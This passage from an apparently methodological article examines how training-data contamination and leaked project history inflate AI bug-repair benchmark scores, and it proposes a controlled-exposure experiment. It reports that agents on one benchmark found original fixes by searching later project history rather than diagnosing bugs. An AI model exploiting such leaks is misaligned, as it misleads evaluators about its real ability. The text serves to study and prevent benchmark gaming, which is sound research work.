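When a Stack Overflow program has only one file, a model can name the faulty file without having seen the bug before. Researchers could instead give the model the question's title and symptom, without the code, and ask for the faulty setting. They would need to run the same test on questions too new to be in its training data, because a complaint about low accuracy already makes some faults more likely than others.

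### Changing the bugs instead

If models do better on bugs posted before their training cutoff than on later ones, the training data may have included the earlier bugs and their fixes. The gap could also arise because the later bugs are harder or involve newer libraries missing from the training data. Cutoff dates are approximate, since companies may continue training a model on newer data. Deep learning bugs suitable for testing are scarce, so a comparison limited to recent ones might have only a handful of cases.

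Researchers can keep the same bug and disguise the program by renaming variables, reordering functions or splitting one file into several. A drop in score may mean that the model had recognized the original, or that the new version is harder to read, so the disguised program should be about as clear as the original. Some clues in deep learning programs are hard to hide. For example, a program that loads MNIST is still recognizable after its variables are renamed. Replacing the data may change which settings work, so researchers would have to retrain the program to check that the bug still has the same effect.

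Researchers can use private tests, such as OpenAI's collection of its own past problems, to measure the effect of exposure only if they compare models' scores on them with scores on public tests of similar difficulty. A test may stop being private if researchers send it to a company's model and the company later trains on their prompts.

Even a model that has never seen a bug can find its fix during the test. Jiang and colleagues found this problem in *DISTDEBUG-BENCH*, where the project history originally included changes made after the bug. They searched GPT-5.4's visible reasoning and tool use for the original issue numbers, which appeared in 102 of 360 attempts (28%). After they removed the later changes, the count fell to four (1%). They discarded and reran the flagged attempts and gave the project folders anonymous names. The search can miss an agent that finds the fix without mentioning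 the issue number, but the drop shows that agents can often find the original issue through a project's history.

### What general bug tests say about deep learning

OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions.

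The 59.4% is the share of problems with faulty tests among those chosen because models had trouble with them, not a contamination rate. It corresponds to at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16%. Faulty tests and contamination can reinforce each other, though. If a test accepts only one of several correct fixes, a model that remembers the developers' fix has an advantage over one that works out its own.

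The audit and the experiments on SWE-bench and Defects4J show that exposure is a real risk for public bug tests, but none of them measures the size of the effect for deep learning bugs. SWE-bench Verified has no issues from deep learning libraries, and Defects4J consists of ordinary Java software.

The effect could be larger for deep learning, because many test programs are short, use famous datasets and can be fixed by changing one or two settings. A model could give the right answer from partial memory, without reproducing any code exactly. But the effect could be smaller, since an obscure forum question probably has fewer copies online than the source code of a popular Python project.

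### An experiment that controls what the model has seen

Researchers could measure the effect by choosing which bugs a model sees before the test. An open model such as Qwen3.5-9B would be suitable, because Wu and colleagues have already trained it to repair machine learning projects. They used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that cost much less to train than the whole model. The experiment could work as follows:

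1. Write 120 small deep learning projects with new datasets, keep them private, and plant one bug in each. For each project, also write a forum post that gives the bug and its fix, and a discussion of good approaches to the task that does not mention the bug.
2. Divide the projects into four groups of 30 and train four copies of the model. Each copy sees the posts with fixes for one group, the clean originals for another, the task discussions for another, and nothing about the remaining group. The groups rotate, so every bug appears once under each condition.
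3. Ask each copy to diagnose and repair all 120 bugs. Mix in the clean projects to measure false alarms.
4. Compare the results for each bug with and without each kind of exposure.

The comparison uses the same bugs throughout, so differences in difficulty would largely cancel out. If the extra training makes a copy better at debugging in general, its scores should also rise on the projects it has never seen. Graders should not know which condition an answer came from, and should score the diagnosis, the recovered performance and the repair separately. The agents should not have access to the web or to later project history.

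The experiment is large enough to detect a moderate effect. Suppose that, of all the bugs, the model repairs 20% only when it has been exposed to the fix and 5% only when it hasn't. About 115 bugs would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference, after correcting for testing three kinds of exposure. The projects would need a trial run first, because exposure can't raise the score on bugs that the model already fixes every time.

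Researchers could also test whether the model is reciting a remembered answer. If it has seen a post about a project with a bad learning rate, they could give it the same project with a correct learning rate and a wrong loss function. A model that diagnoses the program should report the loss function, while one that relies on memory may still change the learning rate. This test wouldn't work if the model had seen the correct original program, because restoring that program would fix either bug. In that case, researchers could change the data so that the original learning rate no longer works.

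The experiment would also need to vary the amount of exposure, for example from one copy of each post to ten reworded copies. Even then, training on a post shortly before a test is different from training on it once among trillions of tokens, and a large commercial model may retain more than a small open one. The results would show how much a known amount of exposure helps Qwen, but not how much exposure Claude or GPT-4 had already had.

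Researchers could use the swapped-bug control directly on commercial models. They could take the repaired version of an old Stack Overflow program, plant a different bug in it, and see whether the model still reports the original fault. They would have to do the same with unpublished programs, because models often suggest common faults whether or not they are present. If a model reported the repaired fault much more often in the Stack Overflow programs than in the unpublished ones, memorization would be the most likely explanation.
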